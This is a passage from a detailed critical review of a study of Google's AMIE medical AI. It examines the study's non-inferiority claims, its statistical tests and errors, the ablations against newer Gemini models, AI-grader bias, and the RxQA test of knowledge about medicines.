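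This is a good argument for conditions where many patients miss out on treatments that work. A heart failure patient whose doctor never got round to prescribing a recommended drug would benefit from a system that flagged the omission. But the evidence concerns groups of patients, and it doesn't show that a doctor is making a mistake by deliberately departing from a guideline for one patient, such as by not giving amlodipine to the woman with swollen ankles.

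The scores are some evidence that the physicians did not often set the guideline aside for good reasons. If they had, the specialists should have rated their treatments appropriate more often than aligned with guidelines, but they did so less often. At the second visit, 75% of the physicians' plans had treatments aligned with guidelines, but only 62% recommended appropriate treatments. At the third, the scores were 79% and 71%. At least 13 plans at the second visit and eight at the third therefore agreed with the guideline but were not rated appropriate.

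A vague plan would produce this result. "Start a drug that slows the disease" agrees with any guideline on rheumatoid arthritis but doesn't specify a treatment. The physicians' low marks therefore seem to reflect missing detail more than expert improvisation. Some departures from the guidelines may still have been wise, and the study collected the information needed to find them. The researchers asked AMIE and the physicians on the form whether they had deliberately deviated from a guideline and why, and the specialists could mark a conflict as justified. But the researchers then combined justified conflicts and cases without conflict into a single favourable score. Counting justified conflicts separately for AMIE and the physicians would show how often each departed from a guideline for a good reason.

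The authors also see it as an advantage that a clinic could easily change AMIE's guidelines. A clinic in a poorer country could replace the British documents with those of the World Health Organization, and a hospital could revise them when a drug ran short. This is plausible because AMIE reads the documents each time it writes a plan. But AMIE writes drafts before it reads any guidelines, so those drafts could still include the drug that had run short, and the final step would have to remove it. The study didn't test whether AMIE follows new guidelines as well as it followed the British ones.

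Liévin and colleagues also did not directly test whether AMIE departs from a guideline when it should. The reference plans agreed with the guidelines, so following the guideline was normally the right answer. The results for easier and harder scenarios are reported together, but the best evidence would come from the harder ones, particularly those in which treating one disease could worsen another. If AMIE's scores for appropriate treatment stayed high in those cases, that would be much better evidence of judgement than its high alignment across all 100 scenarios.

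## What "matched" and "non-inferior" mean here

Liévin and colleagues sum up these scores by calling AMIE "non-inferior" to the physicians in management reasoning, while Google's post on the day of publication uses "matched". Non-inferiority has an exact meaning in medical statistics and is easy to confuse with three other claims, each of which needs different evidence.

### Four claims about a difference

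Suppose two doctors each write plans for the same 100 patients, and one does well two percentage points less often than the other. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so statisticians calculate a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. Researchers can make different claims depending on where that range lies. In the table's examples, they have decided that a difference of less than 10 points wouldn't matter.

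| Claim | Meaning | Where the interval for AMIE's lead must lie |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | AMIE and the physicians could be equally good | Anywhere that includes zero |
| Equivalence | Any difference is too small to matter | Entirely between −10 and +10 |
| Non-inferiority | AMIE is not worse by an amount that matters | Entirely above −10 |
| Superiority | AMIE is better | Entirely above zero |

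A small enough study will nearly always show no significant difference. With five patients, the confidence interval would be so wide that it might include both excellent and poor performance. To show non-inferiority, researchers need enough data to rule out a shortfall of a particular size, called the margin.

Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, since otherwise they could choose one that the results would meet. Choosing it is also a medical judgement. A clinic might accept a system that left out follow-up appointments slightly more often than its doctors if patients could use it at night, but it would be much less willing to accept the same increase in dangerous prescriptions.

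The article's account of its statistical methods doesn't include a non-inferiority margin. The third referee asked the authors how they had calculated significance, and their reply in the *Peer Review File* covers the tests, the software settings and the counts behind every result, but doesn't give a margin either. The tests look for a difference in either direction. When such a test finds none, the result is "no significant difference", which is a weaker finding than non-inferiority.

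### How the test works

The researchers used McNemar's test, which suits paired data. Here each pair consists of AMIE's plan and a physician's plan for the same simulated patient. One of the closest comparisons was on avoiding inappropriate investigations at the third visit, where AMIE scored 88% and the physicians 90%. The authors' reply gives the counts:

| | Physician avoided them | Physician did not |
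|---|---|---|
| AMIE avoided them | 81 | 7 |
| AMIE did not | 9 | 3 |

In 84 cases, AMIE and the physician got the same result, so those cases don't show which was better. McNemar's test uses only the other 16. If AMIE and the physicians were equally good, each of the 16 would be like a coin toss. Sixteen tosses split seven to nine, or more unevenly, about 80% of the time, so the P value is 0.80 and the difference is not statistically significant.

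The same counts give a confidence interval. If *b* is the number of cases in which only AMIE succeeded, *c* the number in which only the physician did, and *n* the total, then a common approximation is:

lead = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = (7 − 9) / 100 = −2 points

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √15.96 / 100 ≈ 4 points

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the lead, from −9.8 to +5.8 points. AMIE would therefore pass with a margin of 10 points and fail with a margin of 5. The pass at 10 points depends on the method used, because another standard method for paired data puts the lower end at about −10.5, just outside the margin.

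Liévin and colleagues name a "primary outcome of interest" in the supplement, which is whether a specialist rated AMIE at least as highly as the physician. This is close to what "non-inferior" means in everyday English. But ties count in AMIE's favour, so AMIE can score well without being better than the physician. By the panels' verdicts in the table above, AMIE did at least as well as the physician in 91 of 100 cases, and the physician did at least as well as AMIE in 93.

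### Whether the missing margin matters

The missing margin doesn't matter for the overall appropriateness of the plan, because AMIE was better on this measure and a claim of superiority needs no margin. The same formula gives intervals for AMIE's lead of 14 to 32 points at the first visit, 7 to 25 at the second and 9 to 25 at the third, all above zero.

The authors' reply gives counts for all 45 comparisons, covering 15 measures at three visits. With a margin of 10 points, AMIE would pass on all 45, though only narrowly on the investigations example. With a margin of 5 points, it would pass on 41 and fail on four: avoiding inappropriate investigations at the third visit, choosing applicable guidelines at the second and third visits, and avoiding unjustified conflicts with guidelines at the third.

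Serious errors matter most for patients, and the evidence that AMIE was non-inferior on them is better than it looks from the article's P values. The tests showed no clear difference at the first two visits, where 96 of AMIE's plans were free of significant error both times, compared with 90 and 91 of the physicians' plans. But AMIE's plan contained an error when the physician's didn't in only three cases at the first visit and two at the second. The lower end of the interval is about −1 point at both visits, so AMIE is unlikely to have been much worse. However, majority votes may have hidden some errors.

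The main claim of non-inferiority would therefore probably have held with any reasonable margin, at least for appropriateness and serious errors. It is less secure for how well AMIE chose guidelines and avoided unnecessary tests. The article obscures this by stating that AMIE scored "at least as well" on all 15 measures at all three visits, when the physicians scored higher in three of the 45 comparisons. The same paragraph of the article also says that the physicians were marginally ahead on some measures.

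### Correcting for 45 tests

The third referee was also worried about the number of tests. Researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05. If AMIE and the physicians had been equally good at everything, 45 tests would still have produced about two significant results by chance.

The authors had applied a false discovery rate correction, which aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the results called significant, on average. The method ranks the P values from smallest to largest, then multiplies each by the number of tests and divides it by its rank. (If a later result ends up with a smaller corrected value than an earlier one, the earlier one takes that value too.)

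One borderline case is whether guideline references supported the investigations at the first visit. AMIE scored 100% and the physicians 94%, with a P value of 0.031 before correction. It ranked 27th of 45:

0.03125 × 45 / 27 ≈ 0.052

The result is no longer significant after correction. Of the 45 comparisons, 29 had P values below 0.05 before correction and 26 did afterwards, with AMIE ahead in all 26. AMIE therefore lost only three significant results, and chance can't plausibly explain the rest of its lead. But the measures overlap, so the 26 results aren't independent.

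### Two P values that can't be right

Two of the results printed in the article are impossible for McNemar's test. The first is the claim that AMIE gave appropriate follow-up advice more often at the second visit, by 100% to 97%, with a P value below 0.001. If AMIE scored 100%, the physician can't have done better in any case, so the only disagreements are the three cases in which the physician failed. Three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time:

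2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

The third referee had noticed nearly the same problem in the original manuscript, which reported 100% against 98% with a P value below 0.001. When the authors checked the calculation, they found a software error that affected five of the 45 tests. A standard tool for counting cases had behaved unexpectedly when one row of the table was all zeros, as happens when AMIE scores 100%.

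The authors don't explain how this changed the P values, but the numbers make it fairly clear. For follow-up advice, the faulty calculation gave about 1.26 × 10⁻²⁹, which is what the test would produce if 97 cases had all gone one way:

2 × (1/2)⁹⁷ ≈ 1.26 × 10⁻²⁹

AMIE and the physician both succeeded in exactly 97 cases. The software evidently counted those agreements as disagreements, so the evidence of a difference looked stronger the more often both succeeded. The other four faulty values fit the same explanation.

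With the error fixed, the P value for follow-up advice was 0.25, or 0.30 after the correction for multiple tests. The authors told the referee that the revised manuscript had resolved the problem, but the article still gives the value as below 0.001 and lists follow-up advice among the measures on which AMIE did significantly better. The other four affected results seem to have been fixed. Only the claim about follow-up advice should be dropped, and its loss matters little because AMIE and the doctors both gave appropriate advice almost every time.

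The second impossible result, probably a misprint, is for treatments aligned with guidelines at the first visit. The paper gives 91% for AMIE and 87% for the physicians, with a P value of 0.014, but a lead of four cases can't produce a P value below 0.125. The authors' counts confirm that the P value is right and the physicians' score should be 78%. AMIE alone succeeded in 17 cases and the physician alone in four, which gives a P value of 0.007, or 0.014 after correction.

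One of the two mistakes gives AMIE a lead in follow-up advice that the data don't support, and the other understates a real lead of 13 points as four. Neither changes the study's main findings. But the follow-up error was published after a referee had asked about that result, which suggests that nobody checked the final text against the corrected table.

### Why 100 cases count for less than 100

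The calculations so far treat the 100 cases as independent, as the study's tests do. But only 21 physicians took part, and each saw about five of the patients. If one physician never writes down doses, that physician's plans may fail on preciseness for all five patients, and the test would count this one habit as five independent pieces of evidence.

Statisticians call this clustering, and a simple formula shows how much it can matter. If each physician has *m* patients, and ρ (rho) measures how alike one physician's results are on a scale from 0 to 1, the number of cases has to be divided by:

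1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With five patients per physician and a mild ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.4, so 100 cases provide as much information as about 71 independent ones. With a ρ of 0.3, that falls to about 45. Nobody outside the study can calculate the real ρ, because the researchers haven't published scores for individual physicians.

AMIE's largest leads would stay above zero with either value of ρ. Even with a ρ of 0.3, the interval for its lead in overall appropriateness at the first visit would run from 9 to 37 points. The smaller leads are less certain. At the third visit, AMIE's plans were free of significant error 9 points more often than the physicians', but with a ρ of 0.3 the interval would just include zero. In the investigations example, a ρ of only 0.1 would widen the interval to about −11 to +7, and AMIE would then fail the non-inferiority test even with a margin of 10 points.

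The patients were also clustered, because the two scenarios for each condition shared the same pair of guidelines. AMIE wrongly told John, the fictional patient with coeliac disease, to cut down on gluten before his tests were finished, and it could easily have made the same mistake with the study's other coeliac patient. The 100 cases are therefore weaker evidence of how AMIE would handle diseases outside the study than cases from 100 different conditions would have been.

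Shared graders and repeated visits also make the results less independent. Each panel of three specialists graded ten scenarios, so a panel that liked long, detailed plans could have raised AMIE's score in all ten. AMIE's lead in overall appropriateness was consistent across the three visits, but these involved the same patients, physicians and graders, so they don't amount to three separate confirmations.

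The researchers could address the most important of these problems with data they already have. They could recalculate each of AMIE's leads many times, each time drawing 21 physicians at random from the original group, with repeats allowed. Each recalculation would include all the patients of every physician drawn. If a few weak physicians accounted for much of AMIE's lead, the results would vary widely between draws. This would also partly answer the first referee's concern about the standard of the physicians.

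### Which side the raters preferred

The ratings on MXEKF, the rubric for management reasoning, allow a more direct comparison because they show which side each type of rater preferred. Specialists rated ten features and patient actors rated seven for each of the three visits, which makes 51 comparisons.

In the median comparison, raters preferred AMIE in 47% of cases and the physician in 7%, with ties in 49%. These are separate medians, so they don't add up to 100%. The ties include cases in which a rating was missing because the rater had marked the question as not applicable.

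The article gives a range for each of these figures, such as 33% to 58% for AMIE, and labels it a 95% confidence interval. But according to its methods section, the summary figures describe how the results spread across the 51 comparisons. The ranges therefore show how much AMIE's advantage varied across features, visits and types of rater, not how much the figures might have changed with different physicians or patients.

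A split of 47 to 7 is far too lopsided to be chance in a single comparison of 100 independent cases, and clustering is unlikely to account for it. "Non-inferior" understates this result, but the preferences don't show how large the differences were.

The specialists' and patient actors' ratings showed the same general pattern. The authors told the referees that the actors rated AMIE at least as high on all the other questions about communication, and higher on most of them. AMIE had clear advantages in listening, explaining the condition and its treatment, and showing empathy. The specialists preferred AMIE's history-taking on every criterion.

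Text chat suited AMIE better than the physicians, which probably explains part of the actors' preference. There were also only 21 actors, so one who disliked short replies could have favoured AMIE at all three visits in about five scenarios.

As the visits went on, the actors gave fewer tied ratings on monitoring the patient and adjusting the plan, and on organising the visit. Their preferences for AMIE and for the physicians both increased. This makes sense for monitoring, since there is hardly any earlier plan to adjust at a first visit, so actors have little reason to prefer either side. It also suggests that the later visits revealed differences that a single conversation would have missed, as the researchers intended.

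The specialists preferred AMIE for building a relationship more often at each later visit, while their preference for the physicians stayed about the same. AMIE may have been better at referring to what the patient had told it before. But the specialists received all three transcripts at once, so a good impression from one visit may have influenced their ratings of another.

### Choosing the right word

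Palepu and colleagues had already claimed non-inferiority in the preprint's abstract, before the final scores existed, in almost the same sentence as in the Nature paper. The cautious wording suited the preprint's weaker results, but it hardly changed after extra ratings strengthened those results.

"Matched" is too weak for the overall quality of the plans, because AMIE led by at least 16 percentage points at every visit and a reader would take "matched" to mean a tie. Nature Asia's press release has the same problem where it describes AMIE as having "performed as well as real physicians" in management reasoning, although its opening paragraph uses the better phrase "at least as well".

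For some narrower skills, "matched" is too strong, because it implies that the researchers ruled out any difference that matters. For example, the authors told the referees that AMIE's and the physicians' lists of possible diagnoses were "equivalent" in appropriateness, but their reply doesn't include an equivalence test. On choosing guidelines at the later visits and avoiding unnecessary tests at the third, the data are compatible with AMIE being anywhere from a few points better than the physicians to eight to ten points worse. The study can support only "no clear difference" on those measures.

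## How much came from AMIE and how much from the base model

AMIE's lead over the physicians could have come from its base model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, or from what the researchers added to it. They trained the model on medical conversations and built the dialogue agent and the Mx agent around it, but it was already a capable general model. Later general models are more capable still, and if one of them did as well when simply told to act as a doctor, a clinic would have little reason to want a specialised system.

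The comparison with the physicians can't show how much of AMIE's performance came from the base model, because the actors chatted with only one version of AMIE. No specialist graded a plan from plain Gemini 1.5 Flash, or from a version that had the training but not the agents. The earlier diagnostic study doesn't help either because, as the third referee pointed out in the *Peer Review File*, the researchers had since changed the base model, the training conversations and the training methods all at once. They couldn't test the old base model, PaLM 2, because its context window was too small for some of the longer cases and Google's systems no longer supported it.

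The referee called the amount of specialisation medical AI needs "a major debate" and, like *Nature*'s editor, asked for experiments that would separate the parts. The evidence comes from tests the researchers ran while designing the Mx agent and from a larger experiment they added during the review. Language models did the grading in both.

### Tests of the Mx agent

The Mx agent tests used the 20 practice scenarios, which have 60 visits between them. The agent worked from a written description of the patient at each visit, without any conversation, and Gemini 1.5 Pro compared its plans with the experts' reference plans. The authors gave the referees these figures, which are the percentage of comparisons that the agent's plan won:

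| Version of the Mx agent | Overall plan | Guideline alignment | Investigations | Treatments | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free step-by-step reasoning, no guidelines | 82 | 82 | 82 | 80 | 87 |
| Structured reasoning, no guidelines | 84 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 89 |
| Structured reasoning, four drafts, guidelines | 94 | 94 | 93 | 94 | 95 |

Structured reasoning (the fixed sequence of analysis, goals and plan) added little here. With 60 visits, a rise from 82% to 84% amounts to about one plan. The last version did much better, but it added both the drafts and the guidelines, so these figures don't show which helped more.

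In a wider set of tests by Liévin and colleagues, guidelines and drafts each improved the plans. More guideline text also helped, up to a limit that depended on the design. The agent did better with documents it had found itself than with only the guidelines the scenario writers had used. Liévin and colleagues conclude that the extra documents were useful. That may be true, but a judge biased towards long, detailed plans would also favour plans written from more material.

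The judge's bias towards machine-written plans is clearest in the guideline column of the table. The judge's prompt had places for the full text of the guidelines behind the experts' plans and for the experts' one-paragraph justification of their choices. The simplest version of the agent was given no guidelines, yet the judge rated its plans as following them more closely than the experts' plans 82% of the time.

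The win rates could still rank the versions if the bias favoured all of them equally. But merging four drafts tends to produce more comprehensive plans, so the judge's preference for detail could explain part of the improvement as well as the high scores overall. The researchers also reviewed five samples with clinicians before settling on a design, but five are too few to measure the effect.

The tests are decent evidence that guidelines and drafting helped a model of that generation, but they don't show whether a newer model would need them.

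### An examination without people

The later experiment was an ablation, a test that removes or swaps parts of a system to see what each contributes. The researchers repeated the whole examination without people. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer general model, played the patient in all 100 scenarios, using the information written for the actors. The system under test chatted with this patient over three visits and filled in the post-questionnaire after each one. Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded the conversations and questionnaires.

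The researchers tested 12 systems by combining three models with four designs. The models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, a version of it that they had trained for AMIE, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the simplest design, the model chatted from a basic prompt. The other three added the dialogue agent's reasoning steps and stored notes, the Mx agent, or both. The system compared with the physicians was the trained model with both additions.

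The table gives the percentage of 300 visits that the AI grader rated favourably, for five of the 12 systems. "Agents" means both additions. The last row is a simple average of all 25 published criteria, calculated from the supplement's tables.

| Criterion | Plain 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Flash with agents | AMIE (trained 1.5 Flash with agents) | Plain 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Flash with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
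| Asks about family history | 64 | 85 | 90 | 95 | 97 |
| Checks that the patient understands | 63 | 77 | 81 | 89 | 96 |
| Probable diagnosis close to the true one | 88 | 91 | 92 | 96 | 95 |
| Management plan appropriate | 78 | 79 | 72 | 95 | 94 |
| Monitors and adjusts the plan | 67 | 82 | 73 | 91 | 96 |
| Average of 25 criteria | 83 | 89 | 87 | 97 | 98 |

Replacing Gemini 1.5 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash made the largest difference. With only a basic prompt, the newer model scored higher than the complete AMIE on 24 of the 25 criteria. The exception was asking about the patient's medical history, where AMIE scored 100% and the newer model missed one visit in 300.

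The agents raised the older model's average score by about six points without the training and about five with it. The gains were largest in history-taking and in the features of management reasoning, such as adjusting the plan as new information arrives.

### What the medical training did

The training improved some results and seems to have made others worse. With both agents in place, the trained model asked about family history and medicines more often than the untrained one, and its lists of alternative diagnoses were better. But it scored lower on 18 of the 25 criteria, including all nine features of management reasoning that the grader assessed, and 72% of its plans were appropriate, compared with 79% of the untrained model's.

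With 300 visits per system, chance could produce a gap of six or seven points between scores in this range, so the fall in appropriate plans isn't convincing on its own. Some other scores fell further, such as the one for handling competing priorities and circumstances, which dropped from 80% to 69%.

Liévin and colleagues suggest that the training may have weakened the model's general ability to follow instructions, which both agents depend on. How the researchers filtered the training conversations could also have contributed. They rejected those in which the doctor tried to prescribe, so a model trained on the rest might have become more hesitant about treatment.

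The researchers say they chose the trained model because good conversation with the actors was crucial to the study. Clinicians at Google who tried it beforehand also thought it took much better histories. That was a sensible reason to use it in 2024. But the study's main claims concern management, and on the AI grader's evidence, the researchers might have got better plans from the base model.

They also defend combining both agents, saying the combination performed best on the vast majority of criteria across the models. But in their own tables for the trained model, it came first or tied for first on only eight of the 25 criteria. A simpler system, with a basic chat prompt and the Mx agent, scored higher than the complete AMIE on 15 criteria and lower on four, which were checking the patient's understanding and three parts of history-taking. The simpler system produced appropriate plans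 in 79% of visits, against 72% for the complete system.

### Whether the agents still help a newer model

Adding the agents to Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its average by only about one point. The model improved on 14 criteria, stayed level on five and did slightly worse on six. The share of appropriate plans fell from 95.0% to 93.7%, a difference of four visits.

The newer model had little room to improve, however. The agents cut its unfavourable ratings from 3.4% to 2.3% of the total, a reduction of about 30%. They cut the untrained older model's unfavourable ratings by about 37%, so the proportional reductions were similar.

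This doesn't justify the whole design, because the remaining gains were mostly in conversation and management reasoning, and plans did not improve. But a clinic with thousands of patients might still care about a small reduction in failures. The newer model checked that patients understood in 96% of visits with the agents and 89% without them. That improvement would be worthwhile if human graders also found it.

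In their replies to the second referee, Cheng-Kuang Wu, the authors gave two explanations for the small gains. The first is that newer models already reason before answering, without being prompted to, so making them do it adds less. The second is that they had tuned the agents to correct the weaknesses of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and agents designed for the newer model's weaknesses might help it more. Both explanations are plausible, but the second is untested.

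### The referees' dispute

At first, the authors presented the ablation as support for their design and put it in the appendix. The third referee objected that the main text barely discussed it "despite calling into question some of the central findings". If the training and the complicated agents weren't necessary, the manuscript had overstated their importance. The referee asked, "Is AMIE already supplanted simply by newer versions of the base LLM?"

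The authors replied that they had never meant to claim that AMIE's design was better than other models. They considered the evaluation method their main contribution, and said they might build the system differently if they repeated the study. They added that they had run the study in November 2024, seven months before Gemini 2.5 Flash came out.

That justifies their choice of model but doesn't answer the referee's question. A reader in 2026 wants to know whether the specialised design is still useful. The ablation suggests that it adds little on most criteria.

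In the next round of review, Wu read the same results more favourably. Wu agreed that better base models appeared to be the main cause of the gains and that this might make AMIE's own contribution look smaller, but considered it "an important and useful finding" because it helps readers see where the improvement comes from. This seems right, since a hospital deciding whether to pay for a specialised medical system would learn more from this ablation than from another comparison in which AMIE beat physicians.

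By then the authors had rewritten the discussion in reply to the third referee, who then had no further comments. In the published article, Liévin and colleagues write that the ablations "challenged the strict necessity" of parts of the training and of the multi-agent design. Their list of "durable contributions" includes the evaluation method, the ablation techniques, the careful assessment of abilities that matter for safety, and the demonstration of physician-level management reasoning "at a snapshot in time".

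The revision was a real concession, but it leaves out some of the least flattering results. The main text's section on the ablations gives no scores. The discussion describes Gemini 2.5 Flash as much better at conversation, but its lead over AMIE was larger for the appropriateness of its plans than for most aspects of conversation. The discussion also doesn't mention that the medical training lowered the grades for management.

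The evaluation method will probably remain useful, because other researchers can use the 120 published scenarios and the rubrics to test any model, including ones built after the study began. The ablation techniques are less clearly a lasting contribution, since they depend on an AI grader whose judgement nobody seems to have checked against the specialists'.

### How much an AI grader can settle

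The AI grader rated 72% of AMIE's plans appropriate, while the panels of specialists approved 95% to 98%. Taking the majority view of three specialists raises the percentage, but in the preprint, where only one specialist rated each case, the figure was still 88% at the first visit. The AI grader's lower score is more surprising because the researchers generally counted its neutral ratings as favourable, but not the specialists'.

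The AI grader scored AMIE higher than the specialists did on avoiding unnecessary tests (96% of visits, compared with 88% to 91%), so it was not stricter about everything. It may have applied different standards from the specialists, or detected mistakes that they missed, such as AMIE's advice to John to cut down on gluten before his tests. The conversations also differed, because AMIE was talking to an AI patient instead of an actor.

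Gemini 2.5 Flash served as patient, doctor and grader, which could have increased its lead over AMIE, because research shows that language models favour their own writing. The authors cite this research when they discuss the Mx agent tests, but not when they discuss the ablation. The bias should matter less when the same model is tested with and without the agents, so the evidence that the agents helped Gemini 1.5 Flash is stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the gap between the two generations.

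Even so, the newer model's lead is probably real. The model was ahead by 23 percentage points on appropriate plans and led on nearly every criterion. Newer models also do better on the study's multiple-choice test of medicines, which is scored against a fixed answer key.

The ablation's biggest weakness is that it covers only four of the main study's 15 measures of plan quality. It leaves out preciseness, where AMIE's lead over the physicians was widest. It also leaves out guideline use, because the researchers hadn't set up the grader to consult guidelines, yet the Mx agent exists largely to find and cite them. Plain Gemini 2.5 Flash might have written equally good advice, but it had no access to the guideline collection and nothing to prevent it from inventing a reference. Nobody has shown that a newer model can do without this part of AMIE.

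The researchers also dropped two criteria, empathy and clear explanation, because the AI grader rated nearly every visit favourably on them. One aim of the training was to improve the conversation, so dropping these criteria makes it harder to judge the training fairly. Unlike the grader, the actors and specialists could tell doctors apart on such qualities.

The ablation also doesn't include a measure of invented facts. Liévin and colleagues say that the multi-agent design and the citations seem to have helped keep them rare, because AMIE's rate was similar to the physicians' and well below those in other studies. But those studies used different systems and tasks. The same passage also contains evidence that the base model matters. On a public leaderboard that tests factual summaries, Gemini 1.5 Flash made things up more than 5% of the time, compared with 0.7% for its successor, Gemini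 2.0 Flash.

The researchers could check the AI grader with little extra work, because they already have specialists' grades for 600 real visits, half with AMIE and half with physicians. Grading the same visits with Gemini 2.5 Flash would show whether its grades match the specialists' on which plans are poor. It would also give the physicians a score on the same scale as the 12 systems, which the ablation lacks. Using a grader from another company would show how much Gemini's grades are biased towards its own writing.

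A firm answer would still need a test with people. Actors could play the published scenarios with a plain current model, and specialists could grade its plans alongside AMIE's without knowing which system wrote them. Even 30 scenarios would probably reveal a difference as large as the one in the ablation. Google has released two numbered generations since Gemini 2.5, the latest being Gemini 4 in late 2026, so the plain model would be much newer than the one that overtook AMIE in the ablation.

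## Knowledge of medicines: the RxQA test

Grading a management plan takes judgement, whether the grader is a specialist or a language model. Liévin and colleagues also tested AMIE on RxQA, which has a fixed answer key and 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines, each with four options. Half the questions come from drug labels in OpenFDA, a public database of the US Food and Drug Administration. The other half come from the British National Formulary (BNF), the standard British reference for prescribers. Both sources list a drug's uses, doses, side effects and interactions, and the patients who should not take it.

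The main study did not show whether AMIE knew more than the physicians about drugs and doses or only wrote more down. RxQA helps distinguish these explanations because its questions are multiple choice, so no one loses marks for writing less.

### An example question

The supplement's example concerns Evelyn Reed, a fictional 68-year-old who has come to the emergency department after a bee sting. She has hives, swelling under the skin and dizziness, with a blood pressure of 90 over 60 and a heart rate of 110. She takes loratadine for allergies, metformin for diabetes and lisinopril for high blood pressure. The question asks for the best first dose of diphenhydramine, an antihistamine, and how to give it:

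- A: 25 mg, injected into a muscle
- B: 50 mg, injected into a vein over one minute
- C: 25 mg, injected into a vein over five minutes
- D: 10 mg, by mouth

The intended answer is probably C. The American label advises against injecting more than about 25 mg a minute into a vein, which rules out B, and D is too small and too slow. A is harder to rule out, because the label also allows injection into a muscle.

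This patient's symptoms and low blood pressure point to anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction whose first treatment is an injection of adrenaline. Antihistamines mainly relieve the itching and hives. The question doesn't mention adrenaline, so someone could answer it correctly without realising that she needs it.

Prescribers also have to find out facts that an RxQA question supplies. The researchers required each of the longer questions to contain all the information needed to answer it. An RxQA question about Oluwassen, for example, would have listed the ibuprofen that AMIE never asked about. The test covers knowledge of medicines and some reasoning about them, but a prescriber also has to ask the right questions, decide whether to treat at all, and check later whether the treatment worked.

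### How Gemini and the pharmacists made the test

The researchers used 800 OpenFDA labels, 300 for commonly used drugs and 500 chosen at random, along with 1,748 drugs from the BNF. Gemini 1.5 Flash, AMIE's base model, wrote five short questions and three long ones for each label or BNF drug, which would make about 20,000 in all.

The model wrote short questions from only the label and a brief instruction. For long questions, it described what makes the drug difficult to use, invented patients who would raise those difficulties, and then wrote a question about one of them. The OpenFDA version of this process could include up to two related labels, so that a question might depend on how several drugs interact.

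Gemini then checked whether each question was clear and had only one correct answer. The researchers kept only the questions that Gemini got right with the label and wrong without it. They randomly chose 100 short and 200 long questions from this set for each country.

Eight pharmacists, four per country, revised the questions. Each question went to one pharmacist, who could rewrite it and its options. The pharmacist then chose the correct answer without knowing Gemini's choice, and rated the difficulty on a five-point scale from trivial to impossible. The researchers grouped the 282 trivial and easy questions as "lower difficulty" and the other 318 as "higher difficulty".

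### AMIE against six physicians

Three physicians per country took the test, first from memory ("closed-book") and then with drug information ("open-book"). AMIE also took it both ways. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with P values from McNemar's test, corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Questions | Setting | AMIE | Physicians | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher difficulty | Closed-book | 50.6 | 41.5 | 0.013 |
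| Higher difficulty | Open-book | 57.9 | 47.8 | 0.003 |
| Lower difficulty | Closed-book | 52.8 | 46.5 | 0.147 |
| Lower difficulty | Open-book | 73.8 | 67.4 | 0.071 |
| All 600 | Closed-book | 51.7 | 43.8 | 0.006 |
| All 600 | Open-book | 65.3 | 57.0 | < 0.001 |

These scores are lower than they look, because guessing alone would get 25%. If a test-taker either knows an answer or guesses blindly, the share of answers known is:

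(score − 25) / 75

On that assumption, the physicians knew about 25% of the answers from memory and AMIE about 36%. With drug information, the figures rise to about 43% and 54%. Test-takers can often rule out one or two options, so the true figures may be lower.

AMIE led by about six points on the easier questions and nine or ten on the harder ones. Each group had only about 300 questions, so chance could easily explain the difference between those leads. The simplest reading is that AMIE was about eight points ahead overall. Liévin and colleagues emphasise that AMIE did better on the harder questions and call performance on the easier ones "equivalent", which is a sharper contrast than the data support.

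This gap is far smaller than AMIE's lead of around 30 points for precise treatments in the main study. The comparison is rough, because different physicians took RxQA and its answer options gave them doses to choose from. But it fits the suspicion that the physicians in the main study lost many of those points by writing too little.

The small number of physicians makes even the eight points uncertain. If the three physicians from each country divided its 300 questions equally, each answered about 100. If physicians' true scores typically differ from their average by about 11 points, ρ in the clustering formula would be roughly 0.05, and the 600 questions would provide only as much information as about 100 independent ones. AMIE's overall lead would then no longer be statistically significant. The researchers treat the physicians' scores as a baseline for comparing AI systems and say the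 scores don't measure real-world competence. They also note that pharmacists often guide and check doctors' decisions about medicines.

### What "open-book" meant

In the open-book test, the physicians received the relevant labels for each question, while AMIE had to search the two drug collections for them, which in principle put it at a disadvantage.

Having to search for the right drug labels doesn't seem to have lowered AMIE's scores much. The researchers tested plain Gemini 1.5 Flash with the correct labels supplied, and it scored 69.0% on the OpenFDA questions and 57.9% on the BNF ones. AMIE, which had to find the labels itself, scored 72.0% and 58.7%. Many questions name the drug, which makes the right label fairly easy to find. Finding the right clinical guideline is harder when the diagnosis is still uncertain.

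Access to drug information raised the scores of AMIE and the physicians about equally, by roughly 21 percentage points on the easier questions but only six or seven on the harder ones. Many of the harder questions presumably required more than looking up a fact in a drug label. On the easier questions, physicians with labels scored 67.4% and AMIE without them scored 52.8%, so access to the information mattered more than whether AMIE or a physician answered.

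### Whether a test written by Gemini favours AMIE

Wu, the second referee, asked whether Gemini 1.5 Flash might write questions that it was good at answering. If so, AMIE would have an unfair advantage over the physicians. The authors called the question valid and gave several replies in the *Peer Review File*.

One of the researchers' replies was that they had removed every question Gemini could answer without the drug label. This is a good reply for the closed-book test, because the rule selected for gaps in Gemini's knowledge and so should lower the score of any system built on that model, including AMIE. It probably lowered the physicians' scores too, since a question Gemini can't answer is often about something obscure, but it didn't target gaps in the physicians' knowledge. AMIE's closed-book lead might therefore be larger on an ordinary set of questions about medicines.

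The reply doesn't work for the open-book test, because the researchers also required Gemini to answer correctly when given the label. That requirement favours AMIE and accounts for some of its improvement between the two tests.

Without any later changes, and if the model always gave the same answers, plain Gemini 1.5 Flash would have scored 0% closed-book and 100% open-book. Its actual scores were much less extreme:

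| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Closed-book | Open-book |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from the selection rule alone | 0 | 100 |
| OpenFDA questions | 48.1 | 69.0 |
| BNF questions | 36.0 | 57.9 |

Guessing again could raise the closed-book score to about 25%. The rest of the increase probably came from the pharmacists' revisions and from questions the model answers correctly only on some attempts. Most of the selection effect had therefore disappeared by the time of the test, though some may remain.

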